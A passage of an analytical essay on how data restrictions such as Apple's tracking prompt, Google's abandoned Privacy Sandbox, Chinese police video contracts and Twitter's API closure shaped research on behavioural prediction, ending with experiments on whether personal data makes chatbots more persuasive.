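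A stronger test would compare companies that lost a lot of data, such as Meta and Snap, with companies that lost less, such as Google and Amazon. Researchers could count each company's papers on estimating missing outcomes or learning from incomplete records before and after April 2021. A faster increase at Meta and Snap would be good evidence that Apple's rule redirected their research.

Little evidence suggests that ATT changed the purpose of Meta's research. Ads were one of the seven priorities Zuckerberg announced for 2022, and he promised more people and money for all seven. The most plausible exception is the metaverse, Meta's project for virtual and augmented reality, whose division lost $10.2 billion in 2021. Selling its own headsets could free Meta from Apple's rules, so ATT may have made the project more attractive. But Meta had bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014, seven years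 before ATT took effect, and it kept investing in ad prediction alongside the metaverse.

### Whether prediction would be better without the rule

A company with plenty of first-party data and computing power may respond to a restriction by improving its predictions, and Meta seems to have done so. But the prompt did not necessarily leave Meta better at prediction than it would otherwise have been. Without the prompt, Meta would still have competed with TikTok and would probably have had most of the same computers and models. It would also have had the missing purchase records to train those models on.

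Wernerfelt and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much better ads would have had to become through research prompted by the rule. If the cost of winning a customer rises by 31%, the same budget wins about 24% fewer customers. To offset that, the research would have to make ads 31% more effective, on top of any progress that would have happened anyway. The actual improvement needed is probably smaller, because Meta still receives data about Android users and about iPhone users who agree to tracking.

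As an invented example, suppose the effectiveness of Meta's ads stood at 100 before the rule, and general progress in machine learning would have raised it to 150 by now. With the rule, effectiveness first falls to 76, and that progress brings it back to about 115. If the rule also prompts research that adds another 10%, it reaches 126. Meta's ads are then better than they were before Apple's prompt but worse than they would have been without it. Meta could therefore report steady gains even if the rule was still holding its predictions back.

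The available evidence supports this view. Eighteen months after the prompt, the relative performance of sales campaigns had not begun to recover. Meta's *Stop Optimizing Ads Start Optimizing Data* (2026), a presentation for advertisers, also urges them to connect their websites, apps and shops to Meta's Conversions API to improve their campaigns. If Meta's models could predict purchases equally well without the data from these connections, the company would have little reason to ask for it.

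Meta's predictions are probably less accurate than they would have been without Apple's prompt, but probably more accurate than they were in 2021. Someone who wants less behavioural prediction could therefore judge the rule a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. The rule may also have increased the largest companies' share of behavioural prediction, since small ad networks could not respond as Meta did.

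## Google's plan to remove tracking cookies from Chrome

Companies adapted to Apple's prompt after it took data away. In January 2020, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop supporting third-party cookies, which ad companies use to follow people across the web, within two years. Google never carried out the plan, so the case shows whether companies develop new methods for a restriction they only expect, and what happens to those methods when the restriction is called off.

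A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads on the next visit. A first-party cookie comes from the site itself and has uses such as letting a shop remember what is in a customer's basket. A third-party cookie comes from another company with content on the page, such as an ad network. For example, a network might store the number 4827 in a woman's browser while she looks at running shoes in an online shop. When she later opens a newspaper's site that carries the same network's ads, her browser sends back 4827, and the network can tell that she looked at the shoes.

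### A deadline that kept moving

Google started designing replacements for these cookies in 2019, under the name Privacy Sandbox. It first planned to disable the cookies by 2022. According to Winaero's *Google turns off key Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2025), Google postponed the date repeatedly because the ad industry resisted and too few companies adopted the replacements. The deadline moved to 2024 and then to 2025.

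Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating the plan in January 2021. Google's advertising rivals depend on third-party cookies, and the CMA feared that Google would cut off their tracking while keeping its own. In February 2022 Google made binding commitments to address this. According to the CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*, these commitments gave the authority a role in designing and assessing the replacements before Google made a final decision to remove the cookies.

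On 22 July 2024 Google announced that it would keep third-party cookies and ask Chrome users whether to restrict them. On 22 April 2025 it dropped the planned prompt. On 17 October 2025 it announced that it would retire most of the Privacy Sandbox, and the CMA (2025) released Google from its commitments the same day.

### Three replacements for the cookie

Ad companies use third-party cookies to learn what interests people, show them products they have already looked at, and find out whether an ad led to a sale. Google built a separate tool for each task.

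Google's first tool for learning people's interests, Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), grouped people with similar browsing habits. In January 2022 Google replaced it with Topics. If a woman visits a hockey forum, a newspaper, a page about cats and other sites over a week, her browser assigns each site to a category. It then picks her top five categories for the week and adds a random one, as slides by the economist Garrett Johnson illustrate. All of this happens on her device.

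She then opens a recipe site, and an ad company with code on the page asks the browser for her topics. The browser sends a few labels, such as "Hockey", and occasionally a random one, so the company can't be sure any one of them is true. The company uses the labels and what it knows about the page to decide how much to bid for the ad space. A cookie would have let it look up every page where it had seen her before, but Topics keeps the list of sites in her browser and shares only the labels.

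The protection is imperfect. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which researchers combined labels over time to identify people with some probability.

The second tool, Protected Audience, handles retargeting, or showing people ads for things they have already looked at. The shoe shop asks the browser to add the woman to an interest group, such as "looked at running shoes". When she opens the newspaper's site, her browser runs the ad auction itself and fetches the winning ad. The ad companies receive only restricted reports on the result.

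The third tool, Attribution Reporting, measures sales that follow ad clicks. The browser matches a click with a later purchase, adds random errors to the report, and sends it to the advertiser. If the error is typically about 10 sales, it barely affects the results for a campaign with 1,000 sales but makes them almost useless for a campaign with 15. One ad company that tested the tool found that the default settings favoured large advertisers for this reason.

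All three tools are data-saving technologies, but the information still served the same purpose. In *Protected Audience Privacy Analysis*, written for the rival browser maker Mozilla, Thomson (2024) writes that Protected Audience aims to support advertising targeted using people's activity across sites, without letting companies collect that activity. The woman who looked at running shoes would still see ads for them in her newspaper.

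### What websites lose without tracking

Economists were estimating the value of tracking long before Google's plan. In *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, Goldfarb and Tucker (2011) used surveys on 9,596 ad campaigns to study the effect of the e-Privacy Directive of 2002, which restricted tracking in Europe. The surveys asked people whether they intended to buy the advertised product. After European countries adopted the directive, ads there became about 65% less effective at raising that intention. An ad that had raised the share of people planning to buy from 10% to 12% would now raise it only to 10.7%. The figure is a poor guide to revenue today, because people don't always buy what they say they will and web advertising was much less sophisticated then.

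In 2019 Google ran a randomised test on large publishers, meaning websites that sell ad space. Disabling third-party cookies cut their revenue from the affected users by 52% on average, and by 62% for news sites. The test probably overstates the effect of removing cookies for everyone, because advertisers could shift their spending to users who still had cookies.

*The Economic Value of User-Tracking for Publishers* (Laub, Miller and Skiera, 2024) found smaller losses. It compared the prices of ads shown to people who could and couldn't be tracked, adjusting for differences such as device and location. Prices were 18% lower without tracking for 42 million ads on European websites in 2016, and 23% lower for 218 million ads in mobile apps in 2023.

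In the website data, most of the value came from the user's identifying number, and the browsing history added little for most publishers. Advertisers need the number to count sales and to avoid showing someone the same ad repeatedly. Topics may have disappointed the companies that tried it because it gives them a rough idea of what a person likes but no way to tell whether they have seen that person before.

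### The 2024 experiment

In the first half of 2024, Google and the CMA organised an industry-wide test of the replacements. Chrome randomly assigned browsers to groups, which together made up about 10% of its traffic. One group, with 1% of traffic, kept third-party cookies. In another, with 0.75%, Chrome blocked those cookies but left the new tools available. In a third, with 0.25%, it blocked both the cookies and the new tools. Any ad company or publisher could compare its results across the groups, and 25 businesses, including Google, sent reports to the CMA.

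The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) summarises tests of the tools Google proposed to replace tracking cookies. Ten outside testers reported how the switch affected publishers' revenue per ad shown. The median loss was 30%, and losses ranged from about 20% to 50%. Google reported losses of 27% for its main system for publishers and 15% for a second one.

*Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) uses the experiment to study more than 200 million ads on over 5,000 publishers' sites. Removing cookies cut revenue by 29.1%, and the new tools recovered only 4.2% of the loss, leaving publishers 27.9% worse off. The tools also slowed ad loading, so publishers showed 2.9% fewer ads. Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*, citing the published version of the study, gives a loss of about 35% overall and 66% in the EU.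 The 35% figure appears to cover only ads that would otherwise have had a cookie.

In *Privacy-Enhanced versus Traditional Retargeting*, the same three economists, Kobayashi, Johnson and Gu, found a much better result for retargeting. They worked with a company that buys ads for advertisers. Protected Audience recovered 46% of the clicks the company lost without cookies, and 43% of the lost sales that followed a click. The recovery rate was substantially higher per ad shown, which suggests the main problem was how few publishers offered ad space through the tool.

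The 46% and the 4.2% are compatible because the retargeting company had already adapted its systems to Protected Audience, while the publishers' revenue came from all kinds of buyers, most of which had not. AdExchanger's *PAAPI could be as effective for retargeting as third parties cookies* quotes Johnson as explaining that the tools can't improve on having no cookies if nobody uses them. He expected more advertisers to adopt them if Google removed cookies.

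Low adoption is only part of the explanation. Seven companies that buy ads tested Topics. Four found it performed worse than cookies, and the other three found it added very little. In two of the three Google products tested, Attribution Reporting miscounted the sales that followed a click by more than 20% in over two-thirds of campaigns.

### Whether companies believed the deadline

Ad companies invested in the new methods while they expected cookies to disappear. Google's case study *NextRoll's Privacy Sandbox testing reimagines cookieless bidding & optimization models* (2024) describes how the ad company NextRoll rebuilt the models that choose its bids. Another company, SMN, had to move its bidding programs from its own servers to people's devices, according to Google's *Protected Audience shines in SMN's remarketing tests*. Google chose these examples to promote its tools, but AdExchanger's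 far more sceptical *No shade but does anyone still care about the Privacy Sandbox* also describes a big engineering investment by many ad companies.

How much a company should invest depends on how likely it thinks Google is to remove cookies. Suppose new bidding software costs 4 million euros and will earn 6 million if cookies disappear, but nothing if they stay. The investment is worthwhile only if the chance that they disappear is above two-thirds, so a company that thinks the chance is 50% will wait. Each time Google postpones the removal, waiting also becomes more attractive, because the company can delay the cost and learn more about Google's intentions.

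Companies had several reasons to doubt the plan. Google had already missed its own deadline and could cancel at any time. The CMA might also object to the final version. In its 2022 decision, the CMA had noted that other companies lacked confidence in Google's stated intentions. Ad buyers also had to guess what everyone else would do, because their software for on-device auctions was useless until publishers offered those auctions.

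Such doubts can make the restriction less likely. Companies that don't expect it put off adopting the tools, which then perform badly in tests, and the poor results make it harder to go ahead. Gu and colleagues write that their findings and those of other studies informed Google's decision to abandon its plan. But the first reversal, in July 2024, came before either of their papers appeared, so their findings could have influenced it only if Google had seen early results.

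Use of Protected Audience rose and fell roughly in line with Google's threat to remove tracking cookies. Early studies found it on about 1% of websites, and a later one found it on about 25% during the most intensive testing. Grib and colleagues then visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026, accepting cookies where a site asked. Protected Audience fell from about 8% of these sites to almost none. Topics was more common at the start. Johnson and Neumann (2024) found it on at least 36% of almost 60,000 commercial sites in 2023. By January 2026, it was on about 17% of the sites that Grib and colleagues visited.

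These studies used different samples, so the exact changes are uncertain. Google's ad business was the largest user of the tools in June 2025 and had stopped using almost all of them by January, which explains part of the fall. But other companies had lost interest before Google announced the retirement. Google's *Privacy Sandbox Progress Report to the CMA 2025 Q1* (2025) records feedback that ad companies had paused testing and wanted stronger reasons to continue.

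The number of organisations registered to use the restricted tools rose from about 220 in March 2025 to 265 in early 2026, while the number that Grib and colleagues saw using any Privacy Sandbox tool fell from 50 to 41. A researcher who counted only registrations would have concluded that the work was still growing.

### What outlived the plan

Google kept the parts of the Privacy Sandbox that are useful even if third-party cookies stay. The most successful is a partitioned cookie called CHIPS, which Grib and colleagues found on about half of the sites. It lets a company embedded in many sites, such as a customer-service chat provider, recognise a visitor within each site without linking her visits to different sites. About three-quarters of sites still had ordinary long-lasting third-party cookies, so CHIPS mostly added to tracking cookies rather than replacing them.

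Google also kept a tool for logging in to one site with an account from another, and one that helps sites tell people from bots. Neither predicts what people will buy, so they are the closest the project came to a change of purpose. But they solve login and security problems that removing cookies would have caused, and there is no sign that they drew researchers away from advertising.

Some of the advertising work continues as well. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, which announced the retirement, Google vice president Chavez (2025) says that lessons from Attribution Reporting will inform a common standard for measuring ads. Google is developing it with other browser makers at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. If they succeed, the threat to cookies will have had a lasting effect on how companies measure ads. Chavez mentions no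 such successor to Topics and Protected Audience, the methods for choosing ads. They never worked well enough to compete with cookies, so path dependence favoured the old technology.

### If Google had removed the cookies

Removing the cookies would have been a much bigger shock to advertising than the GDPR, which raised software firms' costs by less than 1%. If research on ad forecasting pays 1.5 times as much as the alternative, a 30% loss of revenue would lower that ratio to 1.05, and some researchers might well move to other work.

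However, the 30% applies to ads on independent websites. Google's tests implied that search ads would lose less than 10% of their revenue and YouTube ads 10–20%. Advertisers would therefore have had a reason to move money to Google's own services, as some did after Apple's prompt, and total spending on behavioural prediction would have fallen by less than 30%.

Companies were also preparing other ways to track people. One publisher in the 2024 experiment used alternative identifiers and typically reduced its revenue loss by 9 percentage points. Google had planned to hide more of the information that such identifiers can use, including a person's IP address, but later decided to leave IP addresses visible in ordinary browsing. The CMA noted that this could have let ad companies rebuild some of their tracking, even for people who refused third-party cookies.

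## Police video given to Chinese firms, Twitter data withdrawn from researchers

The GDPR restricted firms' data and raised their compliance costs at the same time, so economists struggle to tell which one changed the firms' research. Two other cases come closer to isolating a change in access. In China, police forces gave AI firms large amounts of surveillance video. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ended the free access to posts that researchers had relied on for more than a decade.

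### What a police contract gives a firm

A program has to learn from many pictures of the same people at different angles to recognise faces reliably, and Chinese police have such pictures. In 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang province hired a firm to supply a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies how such contracts affect a firm's other products.

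Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 1,100 firms won at least one contract, and 919 of these won their first from a public security agency, usually the police. Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades with a ministry, so the researchers could count each firm's products. They then used a text classifier to sort the products by intended customer, such as a city traffic department or a chain of shops.

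The contracts don't state how much video a firm will see. As a proxy, Beraja and colleagues counted the high-resolution cameras that the government had bought in each prefecture (a city and its surroundings) and divided by the population. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture had more cameras per person than the median when it awarded the contract, and data-scarce if it had fewer.

Three years after a data-scarce first contract, firms had released about 5.8 more commercial products than expected from the general trend. After a data-rich first contract, they had released about 7.7 more than expected. The difference of 1.9 products is the estimated effect of the extra data, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 2.9. It equals about 20% of what the firms had released before their contracts.

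Economists call this a triple-differences comparison. It compares firms before and after a contract, firms that have a contract with those that don't yet, and data-rich contracts with data-scarce ones. Any police contract brings income and a well-known customer, but these benefits are included in both the 5.8 and the 7.7, so they cancel out when one figure is subtracted from the other.

### From police cameras to shops

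A contract could also have reduced a firm's commercial output by keeping its engineers busy. Beraja and colleagues describe the trade-off with two production functions, one for commercial software (q_c) and one for government software (q_g):

q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c)

q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g)

Here d_g is government data, d_p is private data, and s is anything else that serves both kinds of product, such as tools for managing large datasets. n is staff and equipment, which can be used for only one kind of product at a time. If a firm with 20 engineers puts 12 on the police contract, only 8 are left for commercial work, but both teams can use the same 30 million images.

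Commercial output rises if the gain from the images outweighs the loss of the engineers. It rises less if the firm already has plenty of private images, because the two kinds of data are substitutes. Chinese firms had few such alternatives. Beraja and colleagues quote Li Keqiang, then China's premier, as saying government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data.

In practice both kinds of product increased. Firms with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more government products than firms with data-scarce ones.

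The firm may not even need to keep the video. A face recognition model learns to turn each picture into a list of numbers that changes little when the person turns her head or walks into the shade. This also works on people the model has never seen, so a model trained on commuters in a police feed can recognise a returning customer in a shop, perhaps after some further training on the shop's own cameras. Beraja and colleagues treat shared data and shared algorithms as equivalent for this reason. A rule that made firms delete police video at the end of a contract would therefore let them keep much of the commercial benefit.

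One of their examples of a commercial use is software that follows shoppers through a store and predicts what they will buy. Data the state collected for policing can thus improve behavioural prediction.

Some of the benefit might have come from practice with large datasets rather than from the data itself. Firms with data-rich contracts released more software for storing and transmitting data. But the estimate barely changed when Beraja and colleagues controlled for how much of this software each firm had produced before its contract, which suggests the data or the trained models mattered directly.

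### Money, reputation and connections

Firms that won data-rich contracts were older than those that won data-scarce ones and had more capital, $35 million on average compared with $20 million. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, which makes these differences a less serious problem for the comparison.

Data-rich contracts might also have paid more, so Beraja and colleagues adjusted for each contract's value, the wealth of the prefecture and the tasks described in the contract. The result held. They tested whether reputation explained the result by looking only at firms whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary. Customers would learn little about such a firm from a further contract, yet the data-rich contracts still had a larger effect. To check whether political connections explained the result, they left out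 contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, and then contracts with any government in the firm's home province. Neither exclusion changed the result much.

The economist Matilde Bombardini questioned the use of cameras per person to measure data. In Bombardini (2021), *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, she imagines that Harbin, with 10.6 million people, has 100,000 cameras and Daqing, with 2.9 million, has 50,000. Daqing would then count as richer in data, although Harbin's police would record twice as much video. The published article explains that a dense network captures the same face more often, which makes the video better for training. It also reports similar results with the total number of cameras, so the objection does little to weaken the findings.

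Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that prefectures that invest heavily in surveillance may be better at choosing firms that are about to grow. Similar growth before the contract doesn't rule this out, because a police department might have seen a promising product that the firm had not yet registered.

The classifier also missorted some products, identifying the customer correctly only 72% of the time. If it labelled some of the extra government products as commercial, the commercial effect would look too large. But the estimate held when Beraja and colleagues kept only products that the classifier was at least 70% sure about. More data probably led to more commercial products, but the exact number is uncertain.

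All the firms in the study already worked on facial recognition. The police video helped them develop more of it and sell it to new customers, but the study does not test whether their engineers would otherwise have worked on something else, such as medical scans.

### Growth and civil liberties

An earlier working paper with the same title, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021), analyzes that wider choice using a model of directed technical change that the published article leaves out. The economy in the model produces surveillance software for the state, commercial software, and other products that need no data. Surveillance generates government data as a by-product, and firms that supply the state can also use these data in their commercial software.

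If the state buys more surveillance, developing software becomes more profitable and the economy grows faster. Research also shifts from other products to commercial software, but only if customers readily replace one with the other. The elasticity between commercial software and other products (ε) has to satisfy

ε ≥ (χ + β(χ − 1)) / (1 + β(χ − 1))

where χ measures how easily one program replaces another and β is the weight of data in software production. If χ is 3 and β is 0.5, the threshold is 2. This is a version of the condition for moving research from coal to wind, and it is no easier to meet when the state supplies data than when it taxes them.

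In a numerical example, raising surveillance from zero to a third of total spending increases the growth rate from 2% to 6% and the ratio of commercial software products to other products from 0.6 to 1. But citizens pay for the surveillance, so they have less to spend on themselves. If they don't mind being watched, they are best off when surveillance takes about 10% of spending, and about 40% worse off at a third. If the example includes a direct harm from surveillance, such as the loss of civil liberties, they are best off with none. A government that wants to stay in power may spend more on surveillance than its citizens would choose.

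Beraja and colleagues call the exercise speculative because several of its inputs are unknown. It also leaves out any harm surveillance does to scientists' creativity and productivity. Klarl et al. (2023), in *Authoritarian Surveillance, Innovation and Growth*, model both this harm and the data that surveillance supplies for AI, so the overall effect on innovation could be positive or negative.

The 2021 model implies that, under the same condition, less government data would shift research away from data-intensive software, as supporters of data restrictions hope, but would also slow growth.

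### Unrest and police purchases

Police appear to have bought this software partly in response to unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared police purchases with news records of protests and other unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference, purchases of facial recognition in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software, so they also isolated the unrest that local weather helped to predict, and the estimated effect was larger.

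The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually led to unrest had less effect in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition. Police there also bought more cameras, which would have given the next contractor more video.

Firms that won a police contract just after a period of unusual unrest released about 10 more products, or 49%, over the next two years. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. The increase in products is much larger than the 1.9 attributed to extra data alone because it reflects the whole contract, including the money and the customer. Facial recognition firms without contracts had no detectable loss.

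The earlier figures support the same conclusion, because richer data added much less than the increase that followed any police contract. Part of that increase surely occurred because growing firms win contracts and because even a data-scarce contract provides some video. Still, a large customer who wanted to identify people in crowds may have steered these firms at least as much as the amount of data did. Restricting the data but leaving that customer in place might change the direction of research very little.

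### Facebook and Twitter close their data feeds

Researchers who study social media mostly depend on an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request data directly from a platform. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) calls the years from about 2010 a golden age, when many platforms offered this access voluntarily.

Researchers began to lose access to social media data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. The political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of them friends of people who had installed a personality quiz app. Facebook responded by severely restricting its API. According to Mimizuka and colleagues, researchers could then no longer collect Facebook data systematically without breaking the company's terms. The restriction stopped outsiders from copying what Cambridge Analytica had done,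 but Facebook could still use its own data to target political ads.

Twitter remained much more open. Its posts were public, and a special programme gave academics greater access. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced paid tiers for data access. Mimizuka and colleagues give prices from $100 a month for 10,000 posts to $5,000 a month for a million. At the higher rate, collecting ten million posts for a study would take ten months and cost $50,000. Larger-scale access cost $42,000 a month.

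Reddit introduced similar restrictions, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Mimizuka and colleagues think the rise of large language models contributed to these closures by making platforms more careful about giving their text away.

### The number of Twitter studies

The first version of *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues, 2024) searched eight databases and counted 27,453 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2023. The yearly number rose every year until 2022 and then fell by 13% in 2023.

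That fall disappeared in a later count. The first count ended on 12 December 2023, and databases often take months to list a paper. According to a summary of the revised *RIP Twitter API*, which covers 33,306 studies up to 2024, the number of studies rose by 0.6% in 2023 and fell by 13% in 2024. The 2024 fall could also shrink as databases add more papers.

Even so, growth clearly stalled. Between 2006 and 2022 the number of studies grew by a median of 25% a year. At that rate, there would have been 56% more studies in 2024 than in 2022, but the actual number was about 44% below that projection. This gap certainly overstates the effect of the closure, because a field grows fastest when it is small. There is also no comparison group. ChatGPT appeared a few months before Twitter's announcement, and many of the computer scientists who had analysed tweets may have found language models more interesting.

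Cutting off Twitter data affects research slowly, because researchers can go on publishing for years from posts they have already downloaded. Murtfeldt and colleagues expected further declines for this reason. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of methods for finding automated accounts, suggests that studies up to 2024 were probably unaffected. It warns that old posts will become less relevant as behaviour on the platform changes, and that nobody can properly test a detection method without current data. It also reports that Twitter threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the data they had.

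### Platform, method and subject

Some researchers moved to other platforms. Research Professional News quotes one whose lab is developing tools to study TikTok, and who thinks less reliance on Twitter may be partly a good thing. Large studies are harder on TikTok because the content is video. Murtfeldt and colleagues counted only Twitter studies, so their figures don't distinguish researchers who switched to TikTok from those who gave up. Researchers may also have switched from Facebook to Twitter after 2018, when Twitter studies kept increasing while Facebook's data were hard to get.

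Others changed their methods, and some scrape posts from web pages, which can break a platform's terms. A researcher in Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter* says Musk's readiness to sue has made scraping less attractive, and that the paid API tiers provide too few posts for general conclusions. Mimizuka and colleagues also describe data donation, in which volunteers consent to give researchers their own records from a platform. This doesn't depend on the API, but records from a few hundred volunteers can't show how a rumour spread among millions of people.

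With these changes, the researchers were mostly looking for another way to get data, whereas the methods that companies developed after Apple's prompt were designed to need less of it.

Researchers can also seek data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to let them use public data. Mimizuka and colleagues surveyed 180 researchers about access under the Act, and most of those who had applied had been turned down or were still waiting.

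The survey also suggests that researchers had not lost interest in X. Among respondents who explained why they had not applied for X's data, 15 cited problems with the application and only one cited a lack of interest. For TikTok, 10 cited problems and 9 cited a lack of interest. But the survey recruited through professional groups in fields such as communication and internet studies, so it would have missed anyone who had left for a different subject, and there is no count of how many did.

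Columbia Journalism Review puts the number of cancelled or suspended studies at more than 100. One project that stopped was Botometer, an Indiana University tool that estimated whether a Twitter account was automated. Musk had cited it when he argued about the number of bots. Another team was checking whether Twitter enforced its own advertising rules. It identified ads by a data field that named the application behind each post, but lost access to that field partway through the study, according to *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023).

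### The companies that kept the data

Access mattered because neither the Chinese firms nor the Twitter researchers had a good substitute for the data. But the firms were selling products, so better data brought them customers and a reason to develop more. Most academics earn nothing from predicting behaviour, and many of the studies that stopped were about how bots, ads or false stories influence people. Closing Twitter's feed did little to reduce the profit from predicting behaviour, so the theory of directed technical change gives no reason to expect researchers to stop working on it.

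X itself still had every post, along with records it had never offered to academics, such as what each user clicked. It had commercial reasons to keep studying which posts hold attention and which ads sell. It also had some reason to look for bots, because advertisers don't want to pay for views by machines. But there is little public evidence of how much of the work that researchers abandoned was continued by X, and outsiders can no longer check its results.

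Facebook's record after 2018 is better documented. It kept CrowdTangle open for six more years and gave academics a dataset through a programme called Social Science One, but half the data turned out to be missing. It also worked with academics on a large study of the 2020 American election. Mimizuka and colleagues cite a description of that project as "independence by permission", because the researchers could study only what Facebook let them see. They note that no similar project has followed, and add that platforms have little reason to share data when the findings may reflect badly on them.

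Over the same period, Meta kept improving its own ad prediction. The closures may therefore have increased the share of research on user behaviour that serves advertisers, because they stopped some of the research on how platforms affect users.

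## Whether persuasive language models depend on personal data

A data restriction can hold back a capability only if the capability depends on the restricted data. Facial recognition firms need pictures of faces, and ad networks need records of who clicked on ads. Chatbots can also influence what people believe and buy, but they learn to write mainly from general text and may not need to know much about the person they are talking to. Several research teams have tested this by giving personal details to some chatbots and not to others.

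### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, matched 900 people with opponents for short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

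The baseline was a debate between two people who knew nothing about each other. When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than in the baseline. Without the facts they were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same facts did not detectably help human opponents.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally concluded that the personal facts themselves made GPT-4 more persuasive, but withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The odds of persuasion were 49% higher with the facts than without them, but the margin of error ranged from 3% lower to 128% higher. With only 150 debates in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether the profiles were useless or very useful.

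### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. The model tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

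The team personalised the chatbots in three ways. Some received the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. Others had been trained on earlier conversations together with the participants' views and nine details such as age and party. In the third version, a second model used all this information to choose the most persuasive reply. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and none of the three methods added more than 1 point. Other changes mattered more:

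| Change to the chatbot | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Second model that picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| The same, leading commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 8.6 |

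On these figures, a rule that took away every profile would cut the persuasive effect from about 8.9 points to 8.5, or by 5%.

The chatbots persuaded people mostly by giving them information. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A chatbot can find facts about rents or hospital waiting times in general text or on the web, which helps explain why profiles of users added so little to its persuasiveness. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

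The last row of the table is harder to interpret. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size and differ in the training they received after learning from general text. OpenAI has not published what data it used for this later training, so personal data in the form of users' conversations and ratings may have contributed to the gain.

### Why the results on personalisation differ

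Chance accounts for part of the disagreement, since the debate experiment's margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as small as the British study's. But personalisation also made models much more persuasive in some later experiments and had no effect in others.

Personal data can only make a chatbot more persuasive if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose a chatbot can defend a new tram line on cost or on clean air. If the cost argument moves everyone by 8 points and the clean-air argument moves everyone by 6, the chatbot should always talk about cost, and a profile is useless. If instead half the people move 10 points for cost and 6 for clean air, and the other half do the reverse, using the same argument on everyone gains 8 points on average, while giving each person the argument that works better on them gains 10. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small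 effect they found for personalization as a sign that people differ little in how they respond to political arguments.

Another explanation is that the profiles contained the wrong facts. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites an argument by the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz that a person's age or party won't help a persuader unless the person cares about it. Personality and moral values should work better.

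An experiment on investment advice fits this view. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three drug company stocks with similar prospects, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance. When it tailored its arguments to the participant's demographics and values, 71 of 120 people (59.2%) reconsidered their ranking, compared with 42 of 120 (35.0%) when it did not. Matching the chatbot's tone to the participant's personality had no reliable effect. People who received tailored arguments felt more influenced but did not rate the chatbot as more trustworthy or more correct.

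Few people have firm views on three anonymous stocks, so their opinions about them are probably easier to change than voters' opinions. A person's circumstances also affect which investment suits her. If she is 62 and dislikes risk, an argument about steady dividends is partly good advice, but her age gives her no particular reason to change her mind about school uniforms.

Yazan and colleagues used personal details much more superficially and got the opposite result. They had 407 people set a flood-protection budget for a fictional city after reading experts' advice, then set it again after talking to a chatbot that argued against the experts. The tailored chatbot said it would base its explanations on the participant's job, studies or hobbies, then used analogies from that field. The plain, neutral chatbot was the most persuasive. This is not surprising, because an analogy from accounting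 gives an accountant no new reason to reject a flood budget.

Tailoring a message using inaccurate personal data can make it less persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested short appeals for cancer charities, some tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Tailoring helped in one of their two experiments. In the other, it made no clear difference, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse. A company that loses its records and has to guess who its readers are may therefore do better with a generic message.

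Some studies have also lacked a fair comparison. According to Yazan and colleagues, a team led by Hause Lin ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy across three experiments on political persuasion. In a fourth experiment, the team added a chatbot without personal details and found no significant difference between it and the personalised one.

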